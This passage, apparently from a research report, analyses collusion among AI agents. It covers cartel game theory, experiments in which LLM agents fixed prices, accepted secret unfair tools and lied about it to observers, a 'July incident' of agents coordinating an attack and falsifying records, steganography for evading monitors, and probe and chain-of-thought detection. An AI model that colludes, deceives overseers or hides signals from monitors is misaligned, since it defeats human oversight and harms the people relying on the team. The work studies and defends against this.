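Economists have a standard way to work out whether a cartel will last, and it makes several of Drexler's conditions more precise. Suppose two agents have an agreement that each can keep or break in every round. An agent's payoff in a round is:

- *C* = 10 if both keep the agreement;
- *D* = 15 if it breaks the agreement while the other keeps it;
- *P* = 4 in every later round, once the agreement has collapsed.

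Both agents follow a simple policy: keep the agreement until somebody breaks it, then never cooperate again. Economists call this a grim trigger. How much an agent cares about later rounds depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away is worth δ² times as much, and so on. An agent that always keeps the agreement can therefore expect

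*C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C*/(1 − δ).

An agent that breaks it at once gets *D* now and *P* from then on, which is worth

*D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*) = (15 − 10)/(15 − 4) ≈ 0.45.

When δ is 0.5, loyalty is worth 20 and betrayal 19, so the coalition holds. When δ is 0.4, loyalty is worth about 16.7 and betrayal about 17.7, so the coalition breaks.

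The discount factor can also stand for the probability of another round. An expected total of slightly under two rounds is then enough for the coalition to hold, and agents that review each other's work hundreds of times easily exceed that. Every member must meet the condition, so one impatient agent can break the coalition.

The calculation assumes that the partner always notices a betrayal. If the partner notices only with probability *m*, and an unnoticed betrayal leaves the agreement intact, *P* in the formula gives way to the average *mP* + (1 − *m*)*C*:

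| Chance that the partner notices | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.63 |
| 25% | 0.77 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

This supports Drexler's preference for decisions that the other agents can hardly observe. An agent that can tell the lead about a failed test without the others finding out runs little risk of retaliation from them.

Rewards for exposing a coalition can raise either *D* or *P*. In this example, protecting an informer from its former partners does more to break the coalition than paying the informer does. A single bonus of 10 for reporting raises *D* to 25 and the required discount factor to 15/21, or about 0.71, so a patient enough coalition would survive. Tirole's payment for disclosure works in a similar way. If the operator instead lets the informer return to honest work worth 10 a round, *P* equals *C*, and no discount factor below 1 can sustain the coalition.

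### Copies, memory and the end of a task

Two copies of one model may not need patience to keep an agreement. When they face the same choice with the same information, they will probably either both keep the agreement and get 10 points, or both break it and get 4. Neither can therefore expect to collect the 15 points for betraying a loyal partner.

Keeping the agreement can be the better choice even if the two agents' choices don't always match. Suppose an agent gets 1 if it keeps the agreement while its partner breaks it, and let *q* be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent. In a single round, keeping the agreement is worth 10*q* + (1 − *q*) on average, and breaking it is worth 4*q* + 15(1 − *q*). Keeping it is better whenever *q* is above 0.7.

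This holds only for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its partner will do. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is rational, since neither choice causes the other. A team lead need not settle the dispute, because only the models' actual behavior matters. Copies of a model can also act differently if their instructions differ. A reviewing agent told to look for faults is in a different position from the coding agent, even if both run on the same model.

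An agent without memory cannot punish a betrayal from an earlier round, so it belongs in the last row of the table. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion. But a shared record can replace memory, as the message board did for the agents in the July incident. Forgetting also doesn't break up copies that cooperate because they predict each other's choices, since their cooperation never depended on punishment. An operator who wants to rely on forgetting would therefore also need agents that differ from one another.

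An agent that ends with its task has no later rounds to lose when it reaches the last one, so δ is zero and betrayal yields 15 instead of 10. If both agents know which round is last, each expects betrayal then, so the threat of punishment can't deter betrayal in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. If they don't know which round is last, δ is the chance that the task continues.

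The formula counts only an agent's own payoff. Some agents on the July message board risked their own tasks to help the others, which the formula can explain only if their payoff included the group's success. An agent that cares what happens to later copies of itself might also stay loyal in its last round.

### Cooperation without trust

The simplest reply to Drexler is that agents can gain by forming a coalition. If every member gets 10 points in a coalition and 4 without one, all of them have a reason to look for a way to cooperate, and a designer less capable than they are cannot expect to have blocked every way. They have this reason even if their goals differ, since agents can want the points for different purposes and still prefer 10 to 4. They would have nothing to agree on only if one agent's gain were exactly the other's loss.

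*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (an AGI is an AI with roughly human-level general abilities or better) gives a further argument about prediction, which is that thinkers reason more alike as they become less biased. Biases differ from thinker to thinker, but for any given situation and set of goals there is a correct action to take. Very capable systems would therefore come to reason alike, even if different companies had trained them. In the example, *q* would rise towards 1 without any shared history. The essay presents this argument as plausible but not essential to its case for such alliances.

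Agents could also arrange their dealings so that trust matters less. Two traders who exchange goods in small batches have little to gain from cheating at any one step. If smaller steps reduced *D* from 15 to 11, the required discount factor would fall from 0.45 to about 0.14. If each agent could verify before acting that the other was bound to keep the agreement, neither could obtain *D*.

Drexler's defenders can reasonably answer that agents with different goals have no special reason to prefer each other as allies, and that some might do better by siding with people, as long as people have something to offer. Agents that reason alike can also reach different conclusions if they have different information. And to act on a prediction of the other's choice, each agent must know that the other exists, faces the same choice and reasons in the same way. Drexler wants to deny them this shared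 knowledge.

The reply seems strongest for a few agents in constant contact, such as a coding agent and its reviewer, and weakest for many isolated systems that each answer one question. It also mostly concerns systems more capable than today's, so experiments with current models can test it only indirectly.

### What the experiments asked for

Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how language models behave when collusion might benefit them. Zeng and Rudzicz offered secret tools to players in games. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the auction in which a seller proposed that everyone ask 63. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* used a larger market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied sellers that never exchange messages. None of the four experiments told agents at the outset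 to collude, but they differed in how much opportunity they gave the agents to do so.

| Experiment | Instructed | Offered | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Rudzicz, channel | Maximise survival and points | A secret channel to one other player | Accepting it; agreements to protect the partner |
| Zeng and Rudzicz, hint | The same; once accepted, some hints told players not to challenge their partner | Secret strategic advice for two players | Accepting it |
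| *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* | Maximise profit over the whole session | Optional private messages to any buyer or seller | Price floors, turn-taking, side deals |
| *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* | Maximise profit; in some sessions, keep margins high or be decommissioned | One message a round to all other sellers | Coordinated prices |
| Keppo and colleagues | Maximise profit over a short or long period | Information about past prices | Prices above the competitive level |

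The instructions to maximise profit or points gave agents a reason to collude. An optional communication channel is also something of a suggestion, and *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* expected capable models to take it as one. The behaviour in the last column is therefore spontaneous only in a limited sense, but an operator could still expect it from agents with a target and a way to talk.

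### Secret tools and refusals

Zeng and Rudzicz used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and make claims about them, which the next player may challenge. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. An agent that accepted a tool had to invite a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, the only two of the original twelve models to refuse, did so for different reasons. When the researchers offered advice that was openly available to every player, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused, but Qwen2.5-72B always accepted, so it had evidently refused before because of the stated unfairness.

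A potential partner could stop an alliance by refusing to join. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the secret hint, but 97 percent of the time it invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused, so only 3 percent of the offers led to an alliance. DeepSeek-R1 invited the same model 95 percent of the time. The agent that refused could not warn the other two players, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have exposed the attempt.

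The instruction to maximise points mattered for some models. Without it, GPT-4.1 refused the hint 86 percent of the time but still always accepted the channel, while DeepSeek-R1 refused the hint 76 percent of the time and the channel 32 percent. When the offer raised ethical concerns about the tool, the eight larger models refused at least 84 percent of the time, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half of the offers.

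Newer models refused the unfair offer more often, but not consistently. These are the refusal rates when the offer did not mention an observer:

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Hint, described as unfair | Channel, neutral description | Hint, neutral description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 44% |
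| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is based on 50 offers. The neutral description still made clear that the tool was private and exclusive to two players, so the models had enough information to see that it was unfair. A lead who tests agents only with openly unfair proposals could therefore badly misjudge them.

When Zeng and Rudzicz told the agents that an evaluator could inspect their decision, GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate for the unfair hint rose from 32 to 64 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 refused every offer that mentioned an evaluator, even when the evaluator could not see the decision. The mention alone was enough to change its behavior, so its refusals are weak evidence of how it would act in a team where nobody brings up monitoring.

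The researchers then asked agents that had accepted a neutrally described tool to report whether they had done so. Although nobody had told the agents to conceal anything, they denied it in 72 of 456 cases, and in 65 of those they also kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the observer could see the agent's report but not the record of its decision. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the tool, and it usually denied accepting a fair tool too. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 denied accepting a tool only when it was secret, and Claude Opus 5 never lied. Penalizing agents 10 points if they were found to have accepted did not consistently change the number of denials.

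Alliances generally worked once they formed. Only four small models played the full games, and the tools became available after 19 of 50 games of Liar's Bar. With the secret channel, allies challenged 31 percent of claims, compared with 98 percent in games without tools, and scored about 32 points a game instead of 10. Nearly three-quarters of their 1,869 messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. Everyone at the table could see a challenge, so a partner knew at once whether the promise had been kept. Decisions about whether to challenge were therefore repeated and observable, which Drexler says helps a coalition. An alliance also needed only two of the four players, so the others could not stop it by refusing to join.

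### Auctions with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested AI sellers in an eight-round auction with three buyers. An AI model, o3, read the logs and scored them out of 10 for illegal collusion. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4. It was 71 percent for DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and 26 percent for DeepSeek's V3. This fits the idea that more capable agents find more ways to cooperate, although Grok 3 Mini Beta reached only 30 percent with its reasoning set to high. The scorer was also one of the models in the auction, and a score below 7 does not mean that an agent refused to collude.

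The sellers faced the ordinary problems of a cartel. In several groups, they took turns making the best sale by having one seller ask slightly less than the others each round, so every member had a reason to wait for its turn. Claude Sonnet 4 complained that another seller's aggressive prices were hurting them all. One o3 agent proposed a minimum price to the sellers while making private deals with buyers.

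When the researchers stopped sellers from messaging each other, some coordinated with buyers instead. A seller running on Claude Opus 4 repeatedly fixed both sides of a trade with the same buyer, and one on DeepSeek V3 arranged exclusive trades below the other sellers' minimum prices. Buyers and sellers have opposing interests on price, but each pair could gain at the expense of everyone else in the auction. When a coalition breaks up, its members can therefore end up in another one. In the software team, a testing agent that stops covering for the coding agent might side with the reviewing agent and tell the lead no more than before.

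*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* compared ten sessions in which sellers could message each other to ten in which they could not. Five sellers and five buyers traded for 30 rounds, and the competitive price was $90. Sellers that could message each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices, and the average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. But their average total profit was 451, compared with 613 for sellers that could not communicate. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both prices and profits, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the sellers kept coordinating because it was profitable, which is what the cartel formula assumes.

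Mixing models did not reliably help the buyers either. Groups of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers traded at an average of $89.37, between the prices of the two single-model groups. They had the highest average profit of the three kinds of group, though again the ranges overlap.

Oversight had a clearer effect, but the effect mostly disappeared when the sellers were also under pressure to make a profit. When a monitor read the sellers' messages and the sellers knew that collusion could cost them their licence, the average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24. When a message from a chief executive also threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average price was $96.16, almost the same as with that message and no oversight. A monitor may therefore achieve very little if the operator also pushes the agents hard for results.

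### Which differences between agents matter

Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of difference between sellers, one at a time. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, set prices over many rounds, and saw their own sales and profits. The researchers made sellers patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit. They compared prices with the level at which no seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price.

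| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient seller and a simple trial-and-error program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient seller and such a program after it stops learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
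| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The formula correctly predicts the direction of several results. Collusion weakens when a partner is impatient or cannot see what the other has done. However, the formula predicts only whether a coalition can last, and these sellers often ended up between full collusion and none. Two patient sellers reached high prices without exchanging messages, so cutting off communication would not have stopped them.

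Pairing models of different ability did not prevent collusion. The larger model led, the smaller one followed, and they settled on nearly the same price as two equal models, though more slowly. In the software team, a cheaper reviewing agent might likewise follow the lead of a powerful coding agent. The analogy is limited because a reviewer does not set prices, but it is a reason to doubt that a mix of large and small models provides an independent check.

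### Which of Drexler's premises hold up

The evidence most clearly weakens Drexler's premise that having more agents protects against collusion. Five sellers barely colluded without messages, but about 1,200 agents coordinated through the board in July. The incident doesn't refute his whole argument, because most of those agents ran on one model and could talk freely, and he says these conditions make collusion easier. It shows that adding agents gives little protection under those conditions.

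Diversity among agents reduces collusion only in some cases. Agents with different time horizons, different information or very different methods colluded less. But models of different sizes colluded as well as models of the same size, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly sought an ally from another company. The deals between buyers and sellers also show that partly opposed interests are not enough to prevent collusion, though no experiment here used agents for whom one's gain was exactly the other's loss.

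Limiting communication probably helps prevent collusion but is not sufficient, since the sellers raised prices without communicating. Cahyono's memory wipes give better support to the premise about single decisions, but only in one game and with agents whose collusion had grown out of their shared history. It is still unknown whether wiping memory would also stop collusion between copies that predict each other.

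The premise that one defector can ruin a coalition has hardly been tested. A refused invitation stopped an alliance in Zeng and Rudzicz's games, but one agent's refusal did not stop the attack in July. In neither case was an agent rewarded for exposing the others or protected afterwards, although according to the cartel formula these measures should be among the most effective. None of these experiments kept agents ignorant of their shared situation or combined all six disruptive conditions in one system.

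## Hidden signals and how they can be detected

An operator who restricts communication between agents, as Drexler recommends, must still allow some messages. The coding agent, for example, must tell the testing agent what it has changed. If that note also carried a hidden message, the lead could read every word without noticing.

### What a hidden message requires

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape while a warden reads every letter between them. The prisoners need steganography, which hides the existence of a secret message. Encryption alone would not help, because the warden would see that a letter was unreadable and stop delivering their mail.

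Colluding agents first need a cover message in which to hide a signal. This is a message they might have written anyway. Agents in a software team write many of these, such as status reports and review comments.

The agents also need a shared code, which Motwani and colleagues break down into a set of possible hidden messages, a rule for hiding them and a rule for recovering them. Both agents must have all three, and they can't agree on them openly in a channel that a monitor reads. They might have agreed earlier in private, or each might work out what the other is likely to choose, as two friends who lose each other at a railway station may both head for the main clock. Either way, they have to keep the code from the monitor. More secure forms of steganography can also require a key, a string of characters known only to the two agents.

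The cover message must have enough capacity to carry the hidden signal, which depends on how freely the agent could have written something else. A test report that must be true and can only read "passed" or "failed" has no room for a hidden message, while a page of review comments has a good deal. A coalition may not need much capacity, since a single hidden yes or no could tell the reviewing agent whether to look closely at a change.

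Finally, the agents need a motive to hide their messages, since doing so takes effort and can fail. It makes sense only if coordinating openly would put them at a disadvantage. Monitoring can itself create this motive when agents gain from collusion and lose points only if someone catches them.

### Perfect security

The strongest form of steganography has an exact definition. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an agent writes the text *x* when it has nothing to hide, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that it writes *x* when it is passing on a hidden message. The method is perfectly secure if

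*Q*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every text *x*.

Suppose a monitor that reads only the text raises an alarm at *x* with probability *a*(*x*). Its two rates are then:

- false alarms, the sum of *a*(*x*)*P*(*x*) over all texts;
- hidden messages caught, the sum of *a*(*x*)*Q*(*x*) over all texts.

Since *P* and *Q* are equal, the two rates are too. A monitor that flags 5 percent of innocent messages will also catch 5 percent of the hidden ones, the same as if it picked messages at random. A more intelligent monitor would do no better, because the argument doesn't depend on how the monitor determines *a*(*x*).

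Imperfect hiding methods leave a statistical difference that a monitor can use. If *P* and *Q* differ in total by 2 percentage points of probability, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent can catch at most 7 percent of hidden messages. A single message is therefore still hard to catch, but evidence accumulates across messages, so a coalition that sends thousands of imperfectly hidden messages is easier to expose than one that sends three.

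Perfect security also protects only the text, and does not hide what the recipient does after reading it, what happens inside the model that wrote it, or an earlier private exchange in which the agents agreed on a key. A lead who worries about well-hidden messages therefore has to look for evidence outside the messages themselves.

### What models could do in 2024 and since

The language models that Motwani and colleagues tested in 2024 had only limited steganographic skills, though GPT-4 was markedly better than the others. But the ability to hide messages was growing faster than the ability of equally capable models to detect them. The researchers also tested paraphrasing as a defence, in which a separate program rewords each message before delivering it. They judged it insufficient because rewording doesn't change the agent's choice of what to say and often makes the agents worse at their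 task.

These results describe models that are several generations old. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* summarises later work. Mathew and colleagues showed later in 2024 that simple steganography can emerge from badly specified training rewards, without anyone asking for it. In June 2026, Rippin and colleagues reported that models can carry out secure steganography when they have programming tools and a way to coordinate. This matters for software teams, where every agent has programming tools. Other papers from 2026 deal with ways for agents to communicate undetectably without agreeing on a key beforehand, which would remove one of the harder requirements.

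This research shows what agents can do under favourable conditions, but it does not establish that deployed agents often do it. They may rarely have a reason to.

### When agents need no code

Agents don't have to disguise messages that no person reads. The agents on the July message board could discuss their plans openly because no people were on it. Even a channel that people can inspect can be private in practice, because agents write so much. Wijk and colleagues had so many July transcripts that they had to leave reading most of them to other AI agents.

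Copies of one model may also understand each other's shorthand, as the July agents seem to have done. Unlike steganography, this shorthand looks odd, so a lead can notice it and ask for a translation. But an agent that understands the shorthand could give a false translation, and the lead would have little to check it against.

Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that agents willing to collude can recognise each other through vague public remarks, often without monitors noticing.

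A search for hidden codes would therefore miss much of the coordination that should worry a lead. It would also miss agents that collude without exchanging messages, like the patient sellers that kept prices high. Other methods test for the effects of collusion on the agents' behavior, or for traces of it inside the models.

### Measuring what agents do

Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion by comparing what agents chose with what they could have chosen. In one of their simulations, each agent claims a ticket, a small piece of software work. The team scores more for completing many important tickets, and less when an agent is poorly suited to its ticket or two agents claim the same one.

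A simplified version with three agents and four tickets shows how the measure works. The hypothetical figures give the points each agent would earn for the team. A ticket that two agents claim earns nothing.

| | Payments | Invoices | Reports | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Testing agent | 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Reviewing agent | 2 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The team does best if the coding agent takes payments, the testing agent invoices and the reviewing agent reports, for a total of 7 + 7 + 9 = 23 points. But the coding agent would earn one point more from invoices, and the testing agent one point more from reports. They agree in private to take those tickets, and falsely tell the reviewing agent that the search ticket is blocked. The reviewing agent then takes payments, and the total falls to 8 + 8 + 2 = 18.

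The team's regret is the shortfall from the best result, 23 − 18 = 5. An individual agent's regret is what it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coding and testing agents already have their best tickets, so their regret is 0. The reviewing agent earned 2 but could have earned 6 on the search ticket, so its regret is 4. Nakamura and colleagues define the coalition's advantage as the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the members, here 4 − 0 = 4. If the reviewing agent had taken the search ticket, the team would have scored 22, so the lie caused 4 of the 5 lost points and the grab for better tickets caused only 1.

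Coalition members' advantage over other agents can reveal a coalition that a manager would miss by looking only at the team's total result. In a simulated hospital, researchers told some agents to favour themselves without harming the overall result. When the coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, the hospital did about as well as it did with honest agents, but coalition members usually did better than the other agents.

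Neither figure shows why the agents acted as they did. The numbers would be identical if the reviewing agent had misread the ticket list. The method also requires knowing the score for every possible choice and having a suspected coalition to compare with everyone else. A lead can supply these for ticket assignments, but nobody has scores for every review the reviewing agent might have written.

### When talk and action differ

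Nakamura and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 read the agents' conversations and rate them for collusion from 0 to 5. They tested 19 models, with and without a private channel between two of the agents. One version of the instructions did not mention forming a coalition, while another told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

| Change from the team without a private channel | No instruction to form a coalition | Instruction to maximise joint reward |
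|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose conversation rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first column counts any increase in advantage, however small, and chance alone would produce one in about half the models. It therefore does not show that collusion was widespread in action with little sign of it in conversation. A more careful analysis of the same experiment found a clearer effect on conversation than on action. On average, the private channel raised the conversation rating by 0.51 (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain.

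A private channel therefore reliably changed how the agents talked, but not what they achieved. In the extreme case, which the researchers call "collusion on paper", agents make a collusive plan and then choose ordinary actions. For instance, agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct did not take the options that were better for their coalition, even when they could choose before the others.

Coalitions can also gain without leaving much evidence in their conversation. In a longer test of 50 trials, GPT-4.1 mini's coalition advantage rose by 2.18, while its conversation rating rose by only 0.13. The researchers chose this model because it had shown a large advantage in the first round, so the result is weaker evidence than the average across all 19 models. The two measures had no clear relation across models.

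A lead who monitors only conversations would investigate some agents that did no harm and could overlook others that did. Monitoring only results misses failed plots, and the agents behind them may try again with a better plan.

### Looking inside the models

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Developers can record the activations of their own models, and anyone can record those of a model whose weights are public. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* uses probes, simple classifiers that learn which patterns of activations accompany collusion. The researchers built a set of scenarios, NARCBench, to test the probes.

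The researchers trained the probes on 50 committee meetings in fields ranging from medicine to sport. In one meeting, four agents decide which of two patients should receive a liver. Two of the agents have secret instructions to favour the patient preferred by a hospital benefactor, and they confer privately beforehand. The researchers ran every meeting with and without such instructions. They discarded 14 of the 50 collusive runs because the two agents had not clearly coordinated or had not both voted as instructed.

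They then tried the probes, without retraining, on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news reports. In a further test, two agents at a blackjack table invented a code before each game. One counted cards and used table talk to tell the other when to bet more.

The table gives results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run receives a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The researchers combined the agents' activations in five ways, and the table shows the range across these methods.

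| Model | Committee meetings | Six other kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The middle column covers only three kinds of task for GPT-OSS-20B, because in the others the model refused to collude or its attempts failed the researchers' checks.

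The best method for each model did well everywhere, but no single method was best throughout. The one that worked best for GPT-OSS-20B on the six tasks scored 0.48 for Qwen3-32B, slightly worse than guessing. An operator has to choose a method before knowing which coalition will appear, so the lower ends of the ranges matter too. There is a mathematical reason to expect that the best method will vary. Using the highest score works best when agents collude rarely but produce a strong signal each time, while adding up the scores works better when they collude constantly and produce a faint signal.

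A method with a high AUROC can also perform poorly when few false alarms are allowed. On the six other tasks, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38 percent of collusive runs at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. That figure is rough because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of almost 3 percent.

### Why one agent is not enough

Several of the methods compare agents with each other. Suppose the probe gives four agents in an honest but heated meeting scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8, where a higher score means the agent looks more collusive. In another meeting, two colluders score 1.7 and 1.6 and two honest agents score 0.2 and 0.1. Flagging each agent that scores above 1.75 would flag everyone in the honest meeting and nobody in the collusive one. One NARCBench method instead subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two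 highest, which gives 0.1 for the honest meeting and 1.5 for the collusive one.

The subtraction works only if some agents are honest. If all three agents in the software team hide the failed tests, their scores could be uniformly high, and the operator would need records of the same agents in ordinary work for comparison.

Collusion is also harder to detect among many agents, because *n* agents can form 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 different groups of two or more. Four agents can form 11 groups and ten agents 1,013, and an operator usually doesn't know which to suspect. When two of eight Qwen3-32B agents colluded on the six tasks, the best method scored only 0.64. In blackjack, the scores stayed close to 1.

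Joint observation also requires access to every agent's activations. A lead who rents models from a company would have to rely on that company to run the probes. If the agents came from different companies, no single company could compare all their activations.

### What the probes may be detecting

Reading the table talk did not help to detect collusion in the blackjack games. A Claude Sonnet model caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games, even after seeing examples of collusion from the committee meetings. Carissa Cullen, who worked on the study, reports in the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) that when the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusive, including all the honest ones.

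This is consistent with the mathematics of perfect security, which concerns only text. But it doesn't show that the probes would expose every hidden code. The colluding agents' instructions to collude stayed in their context throughout the game, so the activations may reflect those instructions more than the act of sending signals. The researchers kept the final question identical for all agents and made sure that forceful language did not distinguish the colluders, but they could not remove the instructions.

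Collusion without instructions is therefore a harder test for the probes. The researchers recreated the verification game of Shi and colleagues, in which nobody tells the agents to accept each other's work unread. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the others scored 0.64 and 0.73. The researchers leave open whether the probes missed collusion or some of these agents were not colluding at all.

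Agents that know about the monitoring could also try to suppress the signal. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B agents that they were under evaluation, the best method's average across the six tasks and blackjack fell from 0.89 to 0.83. According to the same paper, Das and colleagues later found that when colluders knew of the monitoring, probes still ranked collusive runs above honest ones, but a fixed alarm threshold could miss many more collusive runs. The missed runs matter more than the stable ranking because an operator has to set the threshold in advance.

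### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the easiest evidence for a person to understand. In July, agents wrote plainly in theirs why they joined the attack on Hugging Face and why they wanted to falsify their records, so a lead who had read the right passage would not have needed a probe.

It is uncertain how long people will be able to monitor models' chains of thought. A 2025 paper by Korbak and many colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, calls this ability a "new and fragile opportunity" in its title. The danger comes mainly from training. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions misconduct, it may learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it. Training that rewards only results could also make a model's reasoning harder to read, since the reward doesn't depend on readability.

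Agents may also leave collusion out of their writing without intending to hide it. In the recreated verification game, at least one agent accepted work without enough evidence in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 found collusive reasoning in the agents' explanations and later reflections in only two of these rounds. Luo and colleagues examined the records that Shi and colleagues released from the original game and found that nearly all agents running on a related model wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work. Both findings could be right, because an agent that writes that a summary is good enough has lowered its standard without mentioning any arrangement with its partner.

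The lead would do better to search the agents' reasoning for information they should have reported than for the word "collude". In the case of the failed tests, it would be enough to find that the testing agent mentioned the failure in its reasoning but not in its report. This comparison works only if the reasoning includes the information the agent has.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose agents collude in 1 percent of episodes, and a monitor catches 90 percent of collusive episodes and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of honest ones. In 10,000 episodes there are 100 with collusion, and the monitor catches 90. It also raises an alarm in 495 of the 9,900 honest episodes. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

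90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

The lead would investigate about six or seven alarms for every coalition found. The next table keeps collusion at 1 percent and varies the monitor.

| Collusion caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 38% | 1% | 38 | 99 | 28% |
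| 5% | 5% | 5 | 495 | 1% |

The fourth row uses the rates for Llama-3.1-70B on unfamiliar tasks, where the monitor would also miss 62 of the 100 coalitions. The last row shows a text monitor facing perfectly secure steganography. Its alarms are right 1 percent of the time, which is the chance of collusion the lead would have assumed without a monitor.

The rate of 1 percent is only an assumption, and a monitor that is nearly useless at that rate can be very informative where collusion is common. If agents colluded in 10 percent of episodes, 67 percent of the first monitor's alarms would be correct. In the original verification game, both agents accepted in 66 percent of episodes. If all of these counted as collusion, about 97 percent of the alarms would be correct.

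### Why good teamwork sets off alarms

Agents that work well together do many of the things that colluding agents do. They share private information, divide up work, keep promises and avoid getting in each other's way. In one conversation that Nakamura and colleagues reproduce, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperate as they are supposed to in the simulation. They list their skills and costs, and one suggests that another agent take a ticket because that agent can do it more cheaply.

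The researchers noticed that models with higher collusion ratings tended to write more and be more willing to coordinate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rating did not change when it gained a private channel, was terse. Some of the rise in conversation ratings may therefore reflect helpfulness rather than collusion. The rating scale describes a score of 2 as mild coordination that "could be normal cooperation".

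People find the distinction difficult as well. Three people rated 36 of the conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.76 when they judged whether collusion had occurred and 0.51 when they judged whether agents had planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. GPT-5.4 agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, so a better AI judge would not settle the cases on which people differ.

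Collusion is hard to detect partly because information is missing. Whether coordination is collusion depends on what the agents owed the lead, and a conversation between two agents may not show what the lead already knows or has authorised. For example, a surprise check ordered by the lead would look like a plot to any monitor that had no information about the order.

Repeated evidence can help in principle. With the first monitor in the table, an alarm is 90/5 = 18 times as likely in a collusive episode as in an honest one. One alarm therefore raises the odds of collusion from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, which is the 15 percent probability calculated above. A second, independent alarm about the same agents would multiply the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, or about 77 percent. The NARCBench paper describes methods that accumulate evidence in this way while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm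 below a chosen limit, but it does not test them at scale.

The calculation assumes that the agents collude either in both episodes or in neither, and that a false alarm in one doesn't make a false alarm in the next more likely. The second assumption fails when the agents have innocent habits that look like collusion. If the coding and testing agents always compare notes in private before a release, and the monitor mistakes this for collusion, it will make the same mistake at the next release, and the second alarm will add almost no evidence to the first.

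## What changes when most of the team is AI

Nearly every party in Klein and colleagues' examples of joint activity was a person. In an AI-majority team, where agents outnumber humans, as in the software team with its one lead and three agents, most of the coordination can take place between agents.

The number of pairs of AI agents grows faster than the number of agents. A team of ten has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of members. If *k* of the ten are agents, *k*(*k* − 1)/2 of those pairs contain no human.

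| Agents | People | AI-to-AI pairs | Mixed pairs | Pairs of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
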